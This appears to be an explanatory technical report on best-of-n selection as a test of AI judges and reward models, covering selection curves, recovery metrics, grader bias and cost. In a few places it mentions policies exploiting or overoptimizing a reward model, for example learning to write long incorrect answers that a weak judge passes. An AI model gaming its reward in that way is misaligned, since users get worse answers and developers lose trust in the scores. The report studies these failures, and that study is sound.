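# Best-of-n selection as an inexpensive test of AI judges

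## AI judges, best-of-n selection and the question the test answers

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares other models' responses. In best-of-n selection, also known as reranking, a language model writes n responses to one prompt, the judge ranks them, and the user receives the top-ranked response. Researchers adopted the procedure as a simple way to get better responses, but it also tests the judge. If the judge ranks well, its picks will be better on average than random draws from the same n responses. A judge that ranks badly will fail this test even if its individual verdicts look sensible.

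One common kind of judge is a prompted language model, a general-purpose model that is given a response and grading instructions, with no change to its weights. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists the forms the judge's output can take, including a numerical score, a label, a ranking, a preference between candidates and a written rationale.

A reward model is more specialised. Developers take a language model, give it a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or an automatic rule has marked as better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formulation, in which the predicted probability that response A beats response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable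 as possible. A one-point lead gives a response a predicted probability of about 73% of being preferred. Because the prediction depends only on the difference between scores, adding ten points to every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

A verifier estimates the probability that a solution to a problem is correct. "Judge" covers verifiers as well as reward models, but a result for one kind of judge may not apply to another. Much of the experimental evidence concerns reward models.

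Developers use judges to grade models, to pick among samples and to supply rewards in training. A grading judge marks a model's answers on a benchmark, so that nobody has to read them all. In training, the judge's score determines which responses the algorithm makes more likely. The same model can be used for more than one of these purposes. In the experiments of *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o graded answers on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and also supplied the rewards for training on factual questions. A grading error makes a reported result wrong, but a systematic error in the rewards affects how the trained model behaves. For instance, if a weak judge passes long but incorrect answers, the model can learn to write them.

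### The terms, by way of an example

Suppose the manager of a block of flats asks a chatbot for a note telling tenants that the water will be off on Thursday from nine until noon. The language model behind the chatbot is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. *Sampling* means drawing a response according to those probabilities. The model picks each word partly by chance, so four draws give four different notes.

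A judge now scores the notes 7, 9, 6 and 8 out of ten, and best-of-4 selection keeps the note with the 9. The judge's score is the *proxy score*, the quantity that selection pushes up. The manager wants the tenants to fill their kettles before nine on Thursday, and a note's *true quality* is how well it achieves this. Suppose the note with the 9 is friendly and nicely laid out but doesn't mention the day. Then it has the highest proxy score but not the highest true quality, and the tenants would have been better off with the note that scored 8.

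To find this out, the manager needs an *outcome measure*, a way to estimate true quality without relying on the judge. For example, the manager could show each note to a few people and ask them when the water goes off. One note provides little evidence, so a real test repeats this over many prompts and several values of n, and tracks the average true quality of the picks as n grows.

### The usual check and its cost

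Most evaluations of judges compare the judge's verdicts with labels prepared in advance, and do not examine the responses it picks in best-of-n selection. For most of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2, for example, Malik and colleagues assembled one correct response and three incorrect ones, and counted how often a judge gave the correct response the highest score. Random choice gets 25%. The best reward model in their results averaged 84.1% over six domains, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a prompted language model, averaged 79.5%.

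Producing the labels behind such figures takes work. Malik and colleagues began with about 3,000 prompts and discarded more than a third. For factual questions, they kept a label only if two language models independently agreed on it. For mathematics, they took a majority vote over answers and then checked every item by hand, because automatic answer extraction was unreliable.

Human preference labels take more work to collect and are noisier. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which took thousands of hours. They trained their labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement throughout. Even so, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. If a judge disagrees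 with such labels about a quarter of the time, it may be making mistakes, or the disagreement may come from noise in the labels.

Labelling is harder for open-ended tasks, which may have no correct answer. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied prompted judges on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric of weighted criteria, and the judge decided whether the response met each one. Checking those verdicts requires a label for every criterion on every response. Zhang and colleagues used the majority vote of three stronger models as the label, which is a sensible workaround, but it means that "accuracy" measures agreement with other judges.

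Even if one pays for good labels, a judge's high agreement with them doesn't guarantee that it will pick good responses. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a prompted GPT-5 score four candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many teams would consider good enough. Its picks achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

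Agreement with labels is no more reliable as a guide to training. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that answered true or false on each criterion with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings matched the majority labels less often than true-or-false verdicts did in all four settings, yet the policies trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Many of those differences were small, but they do not suggest that the more accurate verdicts were the better training signal.

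### Testing the picks instead

The alternative is to treat the judge as a component and test whether the responses it picks are better than those one would have had without it, without checking its individual verdicts. A similar method is to optimize against an automatic metric and then ask people whether the results are good, which Stiennon and colleagues called a natural way to evaluate any such metric.

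*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around best-of-n selection. It mainly tests language models fine-tuned for judging. In its reranking task, each judge chooses among ten responses from a single generator. Judges that score similarly on labelled pairs of responses can differ more on this task. The versions of Skywork-Critic with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters differed by about 4 points of accuracy on the labelled pairs in the original RewardBench. In reranking, the smaller version closed about 4% of the gap between the generator's default answer and the best of the ten candidates, while the larger closed about 18%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the labelled pairs were easier because the two responses in each pair came from different generators, so formatting and style could reveal which one was labelled better.

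Such a test doesn't require anyone to label the judge's verdicts, but it still needs a measure of the quality of the responses, and it is only as good as that measure. Zhou and colleagues used an automatic answer checker for most of their mathematics, unit tests for code, and GPT-4 Turbo as a grader for one of their two sets of instruction-following prompts.

A selection test can need far fewer human labels than an agreement check that covers every pair of responses. With 500 prompts and 16 responses each, there are 120 pairs per prompt, or 60,000 in total. If human readers are the outcome measure, a bare selection test needs 500 comparisons, each between the judge's pick and a random response to the same prompt. The difference is smaller in practice, because an agreement check would normally label only a sample of the pairs, and a selection test that also measures how good the best available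 response was needs a grade for all 8,000 responses. Small effects also take many comparisons to detect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found human labels too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, and used a large reward model in place of people.

Best-of-n selection saves little when an answer key is available, because the key used to score the judge's picks could also be used to check every verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Selection still adds a weighting of the judge's errors by their consequences, since an error counts only if it changes which response is selected.

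The case for the test is strongest on open-ended tasks, where the outcome measure is often a second judge. Zhang and colleagues graded their trained policies with GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model than either of the judges that had supplied the rewards. This is reasonable if the second judge is better than the first and makes different mistakes. If both overrate long answers, the first will select them, the second will grade them highly, and the test won't reveal the fault.

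### Training against a judge

Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning against a judge changes the policy's weights so that it produces high-scoring responses at the first attempt. In each round of training, the judge scores responses sampled from the current policy, and the policy is then updated to make the high-scoring responses more likely and the rest less likely. A prompted judge can be used for this once its verdicts are converted to numbers. In the scheme that *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the judge answers true or false on a criterion, and the response receives the criterion's weight if the answer is true.

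PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the older of the two standard algorithms. Language-model developers usually subtract from the judge's score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. A second network, the value function, predicts the reward, and the update depends roughly on how far the actual reward is above or below that prediction. PPO also limits the size of each step. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipped objective, which does not improve when the probability of an action moves beyond a set ratio of its previous value.

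GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipping and drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The four notes about the water, with scores of 7, 9, 6 and 8, have a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.12, so their adjusted scores are about −0.45, 1.34, −1.34 and 0.45. GRPO would increase the probability of the second note, the one without the day, the most. If the judge had given all four notes an 8, every adjusted score would be zero and the group would provide no training signal. GRPO, like best-of-n selection, depends on how the judge ranks responses to the same prompt, but it uses all the scores and the distances between them.

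Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use judge scores during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a policy can be trained directly on preference pairs, without fitting a separate reward model or running a reinforcement-learning loop. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one and gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. A judge can still pick the preferred response in each pair beforehand, but training then uses only which response the judge preferred, not by how much.

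### Where reranking came from

Best-of-n selection entered this literature as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues wanted a language model that wrote better summaries, and their main method was PPO against a reward model. They also tried sampling N summaries and keeping the one the reward model scored highest, which gave them "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". They used the same procedure to compare metrics, which made it an early version of the selection test. They selected summaries from as many as 2,048 samples using ROUGE, an older measure that counts word overlap with a reference summary, did the same with three reward models, and had people assess the results. Quality peaked at a smaller N with ROUGE than with the reward models, and the peak was well below theirs.

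A year later, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021) applied reranking to grade-school mathematics. They trained a verifier on sampled solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right, so solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as correct. At test time the verifier ranked 100 solutions to each problem and the system returned the top one. This improved on ordinary fine-tuning by about as much as using a model thirty times the size. With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall, an early case of what researchers now call overoptimization.

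*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared selection with training, using the same reward model for both. The system being improved answered questions with the help of a text-based web browser. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, people preferred the result to the unimproved system's answer 68% of the time. When it supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning with PPO, they preferred the result 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggested several possible reasons for the gap. Sixty-four attempts at browsing the web use far more computation than one, and reinforcement learning needs careful tuning. The reward model had also been trained mostly on outputs from imitation-trained and reranked systems, which may have made it easier for reinforcement learning to exploit.

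So a single reward model looked considerably more useful in selection than in training. This leaves open what best-of-n selection measures as a test of judges, since the result depends on the policy, the candidates and the outcome measure as well as the judge. It also leaves open whether a judge's performance in selection predicts the results of training with its rewards.

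## How the test is run and scored

To run a selection test, the tester samples a pool of N responses to each prompt, has the judge score each response, and grades each response with the outcome measure. The tester then uses the stored scores and grades to work out, for each n from 1 to N, which response the judge would pick from n candidates, and averages the grades of these picks over the prompts. The selection curve plots these averages against n.

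### The pool of responses

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a typical set-up. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and each of 20 reward models then picked the one it scored highest. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, was set to 1, leaving the policy's probabilities unchanged. At a temperature near zero, the 16 responses would have been almost identical, so no judge's choice could have been much better than a random one.

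The prompts should come from the kind of work the judge will do, because a judge that is good at mathematics may be poor at code. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, drew up to 500 prompts from each of five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training against a reward model.) They sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models, because a judge may find one model's mistakes harder to spot than another's.

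All the responses to a prompt in a pool should normally come from one policy. Landesberg's main benchmark instead used two responses from one model, a third from the same model with different standing instructions, and a fourth from a larger model. That is a reasonable test of how well a judge chooses among systems, but the candidates are not interchangeable draws, so the result can't be treated as the n = 4 point on a curve that continues to n = 8 or n = 16.

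The responses and their grades don't depend on the judge, so the same pool can be used to test any number of judges. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses per prompt with a single 8-billion-parameter model, ranked them with 113 reward models, and calculated benchmark scores using each reward model's top-ranked response as the answer. For tasks that were harder to check, Zhou and colleagues graded the responses once, including those no judge picked, and stored the grades. GPT-4o graded the responses to one set of mathematics problems, and it may not give the same response the same grade twice. Regrading for each judge could therefore have made the judges' scores differ for reasons unrelated to their choices.

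### From one pool to a whole curve

An appendix to the WebGPT paper by Nakano and colleagues gives an efficient way to estimate the quality of the judge's pick at each n. Any n responses from a pool of N independent draws are themselves a fair sample of n, so one can average the grade of the top-scoring response over every subset of size n. A pool of 16 responses contains 12,870 subsets of size 8. Drawing new responses for each pick would be wasteful, since even one pick at each n from 1 to 16 would take 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136 responses per prompt.

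Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the responses to a prompt by judge score, from lowest to highest, and let q_i be the true quality of the response in position i. The response in position i is the judge's pick from a subset only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. There are C(i − 1, n − 1) such subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and there are C(N, n) subsets altogether. The expected quality of the pick is therefore

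Q(n) = Σ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × q_i, summing over i from n to N.

The weights add up to 1, and more weight goes to the top of the judge's ranking as n grows. The estimator is unbiased, so it would be right on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Gao and colleagues used it to estimate both the proxy scores and the true quality. OpenAI's post on the mathematics of best-of-n selection, *Measuring Goodhart's law*, describes the estimator less formally.

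For example, the judge scored the four notes about the water 6, 7, 8 and 9. A note has a quality of 1 if tenants who read it know when to fill their kettles, and 0 otherwise. If only the note that scored 8 meets this standard, the qualities in ascending order of judge score are 0, 0, 1 and 0.

| n | Weights on the notes scored 6, 7, 8 and 9 | Judge's pick | Perfect selector's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
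| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

When n = 2, the four notes form six possible pairs. The good note is in three of them, and the judge picks it over the notes scored 6 and 7 but not over the friendly note that leaves out the day. When n = 4, the judge always picks the friendly note, so the judge's curve rises a little and then falls to zero. The perfect selector's curve comes from the same formula, with the notes sorted by quality instead of judge score. When each response is either right or wrong and c of the N responses are right, the perfect selector's curve equals 1 − C(N − c, n)/C(N, n), the chance that a subset of n responses contains at least one right answer.

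The curve for one prompt is jagged, and averaging over hundreds of prompts smooths it. A smooth curve can still be wrong, because neighbouring points reuse the same responses and so tend to err in the same direction. The right-hand end is the least certain, because at n = N each prompt has only one subset and its estimate rests on a single pick. It therefore helps to sample a pool larger than the largest n of interest.

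The formula requires a strict ranking, but judges often give several responses the same score. Landesberg breaks ties at random. Zhou and colleagues keep all the tied responses and average their quality, which gives the same result in expectation, and they also report the best and worst results that tie-breaking could produce. In the formula, averaging means replacing the quality of each tied response with the average for its group.

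A judge that compares responses in pairs needs more care. Zhou and colleagues have such a judge compare every pair in the pool and pick the response with the most wins. A response's number of wins depends on which others are present, so four responses may rank differently among themselves than they do in the full pool of ten. If the tester stores every verdict, the tester can easily draw random subsets of four, recount the wins within each, and average the results without calling the judge again.

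Frick and colleagues reduce each curve to three numbers. The first is the curve's highest point, and the second is its value at the largest n. If the second is lower than the first, quality fell after its peak. For the water notes, these two numbers are 0.33 and 0. The third is the squared difference between the quality of the judge's pick and that of the best candidate, averaged over all n. With right-or-wrong grades, the squared difference is 1 when the judge picks a wrong answer although a right one was available, and 0 otherwise, so the average is the rate of such mistakes. The highest point slightly overstates the judge's performance, because the best n is chosen after seeing the whole curve. Anyone who plans to use the judge at its best n should find that n on one set of prompts and measure quality on another.

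### Baselines, recovery and helpfulness

An accuracy of 85% for a judge's picks means little unless we know how accurate the policy is without the judge. Four baselines are commonly used for this comparison.

The expected quality of a random pick is the pool's average quality, which is also the value of the selection curve at n = 1. A judge whose picks are no better than this on average doesn't help select better responses.

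Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step instead of sampling. It produces one response and requires no judge. Greedy responses are often better than sampled ones because sampling occasionally picks an improbable token that leads to a mistake.

Majority vote can be used when responses end in a short answer that a program can extract. It returns the most common answer in the whole pool, without using a judge.

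The perfect selector's score is the highest any judge can reach. That score depends on the policy and on n, because even a perfect selector can't pick a right answer that the policy never wrote.

Recovery places the judge between random choice and the ceiling:

recovery = (judge − random) / (perfect − random)

Each term is averaged over all prompts before the division, because the ratio for a single prompt is undefined when its candidates are all equally good. In the water example, recovery is 1/3 at n = 2, zero at n = 3 and −1/3 at n = 4.

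Landesberg reports recovery together with top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the judge picks the best candidate. A judge that always picked the second-best candidate would have a top-1 accuracy of zero, but its recovery would depend on the candidates' qualities. In one of Landesberg's illustrations, four candidates have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Random choice averages about 0.74, so this judge's recovery would be about −27%. On a prompt with three excellent candidates and one terrible one, the judge would lose almost no quality by picking the second-best.

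Zhou and colleagues measure from greedy decoding instead, and call the result normalized helpfulness:

helpfulness = (judge − greedy) / (perfect − greedy)

A judge can have positive recovery and negative helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write ten responses to each problem in GSM8K, the set of grade-school mathematics problems that Cobbe and colleagues introduced. A random pick was right 82.08% of the time, the greedy response 85.67% and the perfect selector's pick 96.44%. Prometheus 2 7B, a small language model fine-tuned for judging, picked a correct response 85.22% of the time. Its recovery is 3.14/14.36, or about 22%, so its rankings contained information about which answers were right. Its helpfulness is −0.45/10.77, or about −4%. Someone using this judge would have done slightly worse than by taking the greedy response, even after generating and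 comparing ten responses. Majority vote, which uses no judge, was right 90.83% of the time.

Recovery and helpfulness differ only in their zero point: helpfulness = (recovery − g)/(1 − g), where g is the recovery of greedy decoding. Here g is 25%, so a judge's recovery must exceed 25% on these problems for it to be worth using. On tasks where greedy responses are no better than sampled ones, g is zero and the two scores are equal.

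Greedy decoding is the right comparison for deciding whether to put a judge into a product, as is majority vote where it applies. Recovery is better for studying the judge, because the strength of the greedy response depends on the policy rather than the judge. Each of Zhou and colleagues' pools of ten contains nine sampled responses and the greedy one, so their "random" baseline is a little higher than the average of sampled responses alone, and the estimator in the previous part would not strictly apply.

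Other papers report gains differently. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of reward models, gives the relative improvement in accuracy over greedy decoding. By that measure, a rise from 20% to 25% is an improvement of a quarter, while a rise from 80% to 85% is only a sixteenth, even if the second judge came closer to its ceiling. Gains from different papers often can't be compared until the reader finds the baselines and recalculates.

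### Choosing the outcome measure

True quality, which this report has so far treated as known, has to be measured in practice, and each of the usual methods has its own faults.

Answer keys are inexpensive and don't depend on anyone's taste in prose. They work only for questions with a definite answer, and they don't measure the quality of the reasoning. A policy that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time, and a judge that correctly rejects the bad reasoning behind a lucky guess will lose credit. Scoring with a key also requires a way to find the final answer in the response. For the mathematics problems that GPT-4o graded, Zhou and colleagues first had the policy summarise its own final answer.

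Unit tests do the same job for programming by running code on prepared inputs and checking the outputs. Code that passes may still be slow, unreadable or wrong on inputs the tests don't cover. Similar programs can check whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit. When Frick and colleagues use such checks, they assume that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. This seems right for mathematics but less obviously so for requests that include a formatting rule.

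Human votes are closer to what most developers care about. Readers should see the judge's pick and the random response unlabelled and in random order. If there is no gain, the pick will win half the time. But each vote applies only to two particular responses, so a different judge or a different n means different picks and new votes, and sharing a pool saves much less work. Judges also can't be compared with a perfect selector unless people rank the whole pool. Readers make mistakes too, especially if they don't check what they read. In one comparison, Nakano and colleagues told readers to look up any claim that wasn't obvious to them and warned that answers might contain subtly fabricated information.

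The remaining option is to have another model grade the responses, which can cover the whole pool on any kind of task. Nakano and colleagues wanted to predict human preferences at many values of n without collecting votes for each, so they trained a second reward model on a separate part of their data and used it to grade the first model's picks. Its predictions closely matched human preferences up to n = 64. They expected it to overestimate human preference at much larger n, because selection would eventually find responses that both models overrated.

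### When the grader shares the judge's tastes

If the judge and the grader both favour long answers, the test can overstate how much better the judge's picks are than random ones. Suppose the picks are 0.2 points better on a ten-point scale and 100 words longer. An unbiased grader would report a gain of 0.2, but a grader that adds 0.3 points for every extra 100 words would report 0.5. The inflation also grows with n if the picks keep getting longer, so the measured curve can keep rising after true quality has levelled off. In the extreme case, where the judge is also the grader, recovery is 100% at every n, whatever the responses are like.

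Independent mistakes by the grader make a good judge look worse than it is, whereas biases the grader shares with the judge make a bad judge look better. If the grader's errors are random and unrelated to the judge's scores, they cancel out in the averages for the judge and for random choice. They don't cancel for the perfect selector, because it takes the response with the highest grade and so favors responses that were graded too high by chance. This inflates its average and lowers the judge's recovery. For example, if 16 responses were equally good and the grader's errors had a standard deviation of one point, the perfect selector would appear to gain almost 1.8 points over random choice. A recovery figure based on a model's grades may contain both kinds of error, and readers can't tell from the figure alone which is larger.

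Frick and colleagues avoided the problem by using human votes and benchmarks with checkable answers as ground truth, instead of language-model judges. Gao and colleagues avoided it by training their smaller reward models on labels from a large one, whose scores were the truth by definition within the experiment. They acknowledged that the results might not carry over to real settings, and gave as one possible reason that reward models are substantially correlated with one another.

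When a model has to do the grading, some precautions are inexpensive. The grader can come from a different developer than the judge and have different training data. Human readers can compare a small sample of picks with random responses to check whether they prefer the picks about as strongly as the grader does. The test can also include a deliberately crude judge, such as one that always picks the longest response. If that judge's picks are graded nearly as high as those of the judge under test, either length is a sign of quality on these prompts or the grader gives longer responses higher grades regardless of quality. A few dozen human comparisons should be enough to tell which.

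### Comparing two judges

Because all judges choose from the same pool, they can be compared prompt by prompt, which makes small differences much easier to detect. For example, if judge A picks a correct response on 300 of 500 mathematics problems and judge B on 280, the difference is four percentage points. If each judge were tested on a separate set of 500 problems, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about −2 to 10 points, too wide to show which judge is better. On a shared pool, the judges often pick the same response, or different responses that are both right or both wrong. If A alone is right on 40 problems and B alone on 20, only those 60 problems affect the difference, and the interval shrinks to roughly 1 to 7 points.

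Intervals for curves and for recovery have no such simple formula, so the usual method is resampling. Each resample draws 500 prompts at random, with replacement, from the original 500, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The result is recalculated for each of many resamples, and the middle 95% of these results gives the interval. Each prompt should be drawn with all its responses, because responses to the same prompt tend to be good or bad together. Treating the 8,000 responses as independent would usually make the interval far too narrow. Using 5,000 prompts and 1,000 resamples, Landesberg put the recovery of GPT-5 between 18.9% and 23.3%. With 500 prompts the interval would be about three times as wide, or about seven points either side of the estimate.

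A judge can't be evaluated on prompts where the candidates are all right or all wrong, so Frick and colleagues discard them. This raises the apparent gain but doesn't change recovery. Suppose that of 500 prompts, the candidates are all right on 200, all wrong on 100 and mixed on the other 200. On the mixed prompts, random choice is right 50% of the time and the judge 65%, a gain of 15 points out of a possible 50. Over all 500, random choice is right 60% of the time, the judge 66% and a perfect selector 80%, so the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20. Recovery is 30% in both cases. The 15-point gain is easier to measure, but users would notice only the 6-point gain.

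Frick and colleagues also discard most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses are right, partly to get rid of lucky guesses, and this changes recovery. A good judge could make an enormous difference on a problem that the policy solves twice in 32 attempts, and leaving that problem out hides both the possible gain and whether the judge achieves it. Their curves are suitable for ranking reward models, but they don't estimate how much a given product would improve.

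### What the test costs

With 500 prompts and n = 16, the policy generates 8,000 responses and the outcome measure grades each one. Both steps happen only once. Each judge that scores responses one at a time then makes 8,000 scoring calls. On each call, a reward model reads the response and produces one number. A prompted judge that writes out its reasoning first may need as much computation per call as the policy needed to write the response.

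Comparing every pair takes many more calls, 60,000 for the same pool. Many judges favour the first response they see, or the second, so Zhou and colleagues present each pair in both orders and give each response half a point if the verdicts conflict. That would bring the total to 120,000 calls. Frick and colleagues, whose pools of 32 contain 496 pairs per prompt, did not compare every pair. They gave language-model judges a separate task with five pairs per prompt. A knockout tournament would need only 15 comparisons per prompt, or 7,500 calls, but it produces a winner and not a full ranking, so it gives only one point on the curve.

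Training needs a separate run for every judge. To find out which of their measurements predicted training results, Frick and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, for a total of 128,000, 16 times as many as in the selection test above. They could use the same responses for all nine reward models because they trained with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of pairs. They still had to train nine language models, put them on a public website and collect 12,190 human votes to rank them. They called the process "exceedingly expensive" and said they stopped at nine because of the cost.

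Reinforcement learning doesn't allow even that much sharing. Each judge needs its own responses, because they come from a policy that changes as it learns from that judge. In the WebGPT work, the run for the largest model collected 65,536 steps per iteration and stopped after 18 iterations, a total of about 1.2 million steps. Each step was a single action of at most 64 tokens, and one answer took many steps, so the total isn't directly comparable with 8,000 complete responses. It also excludes the computation for updating the weights and any further runs needed to find good settings. Malik and colleagues ran the selection test on 113 reward models but trained policies with PPO against only 17.

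The saving holds only for modest values of n. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically move the policy some distance from its starting point before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n selection would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the same distance. For 500 prompts, that means generating 30 million responses, which removes the saving.

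## What decides the size of the gain

The gain from best-of-n selection depends on how well the judge ranks responses to the same prompt, how much those responses differ in quality, and how many there are. A simple statistical model shows how these factors combine and gives a figure to compare a real judge against. A different model applies to judges that only accept or reject, and in that model the gain soon reaches a limit.

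### The normal model

Suppose that the judge scores and true qualities of the policy's responses to one prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. Let μ be the average quality and σ its standard deviation, and let z be a response's judge score in standard units, so that z averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. The average quality of the responses with a given score then lies on a straight line:

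average quality at score z = μ + r × σ × z

The judge picks the response with the highest z. Write m(n) for the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. The pick has an expected score of m(n), so its expected quality is μ + r × σ × m(n). A random response has an expected quality of μ, which leaves

gain = r × σ × m(n)

The value of m(n) is about 0.56 for n = 2, 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16. For example, if quality averages 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and r is 0.4, best-of-4 selection raises the average to 6.6 and best-of-16 to 7.1. A perfect selector (a judge with r = 1) would raise it to 7.5 with best-of-4 and 8.6 with best-of-16.

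Dividing the judge's gain by the perfect selector's cancels σ and m(n) and leaves r. Recovery therefore equals r at every n in this model, as Landesberg points out in an appendix. For example, a judge with a correlation of 0.4 gets 40% of the available improvement whether it chooses from 4 responses or 400.

The returns from a larger n diminish quickly, because m(n) grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of n. Going from 4 responses to 16 adds 0.74 to m(n), and going from 16 to 64 adds another 0.58. At n = 1,000, m(n) is only 3.24. A better judge can replace a lot of sampling. A judge with r = 0.5 gains about as much from 4 responses as one with r = 0.3 gains from 16. The straight line means that the model can't produce curves that rise and then fall, although real judges do produce them.

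### Variety among the candidates

The spread of the grades, measured by their standard deviation σ, depends on the policy and the prompt. If grades are right-or-wrong and the policy solves a problem with probability p, σ is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 when the policy solves the problem half the time, about 0.1 when it solves it once in a hundred attempts, and zero when it always or never solves it.

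Averages over prompts can hide how many prompts get answers that barely vary in quality. In an example from Iyengar (2026), *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, a perfect selector would find a right answer among ten attempts 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

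Drawing responses from a second model helps only if that model succeeds where the first fails. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. Iyengar found that mixing the two models' responses added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points it would have added if their failures had been independent.

Under the normal model, recovery over many prompts is the average of the judge's correlations on each prompt, weighted by σ, so prompts with more variety count more. Suppose a judge has a correlation of 0.8 on a prompt where σ is 0.5 and 0.2 on a prompt where σ is 2. The plain average is 0.5, but recovery is only 32%, because the judge does worse on the prompt where there is more to gain.

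### Judges that accept or reject

Unit tests pass or fail a program, and many prompted judges answer only "correct" or "incorrect". With such a judge, the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. Let p be the policy's accuracy on a problem, t the share of right answers the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. The judge's precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are right, is

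precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Iyengar proves that, if the answers are independent draws, the chance of returning a right one equals the judge's precision multiplied by the chance that the judge accepts at least one of the n answers. As n grows, the second factor approaches 1 but the precision doesn't change, so selection can't raise the chance of returning a right answer above the precision.

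Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 18 of the 20 right ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so its precision is 18/26, or about 0.69.

| n | Judge's pick is right | Perfect selector's pick is right | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | – |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 75% |
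| 8 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 68% |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 63% |
| No limit | 0.69 | 1.00 | 62% |

Sixteen answers are almost enough to reach the ceiling. Recovery falls as n grows because this judge can't distinguish one accepted answer from another. In the normal model, recovery stays the same. The table is calculated for a system that picks at random if the judge rejects every answer. Iyengar counts that case as a failure, which makes little difference here beyond n = 4 but can matter a lot at n = 1. In one of his tests, a language model checked an agent's fixes to software bugs. With a single attempt per bug, discarding the fixes the model rejected lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

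Wrong acceptances lower the ceiling far more than wrong rejections do. In the example, accepting every right answer would raise the ceiling only from 0.69 to 0.71, while halving the share of wrong answers accepted would raise it to 0.82. Drawing more samples can usually replace a wrongly rejected answer. The ceiling also depends on the policy. The same judge has a precision of 0.90 on problems that the policy solves half the time and 0.32 on those it solves 5% of the time.

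The formula therefore has to be applied to each problem separately. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 40% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average accuracy is still 20%, but the ceiling is 0.86 on the first half and zero on the second, an average of 0.43.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured such ceilings with unit tests as the judge. They sampled at least 200 programs per task from models of different strengths on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. They used the benchmark's original tests to accept or reject each program, and a much larger set of tests to measure whether it was correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Several models' accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of sampling would have let those models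 catch up.

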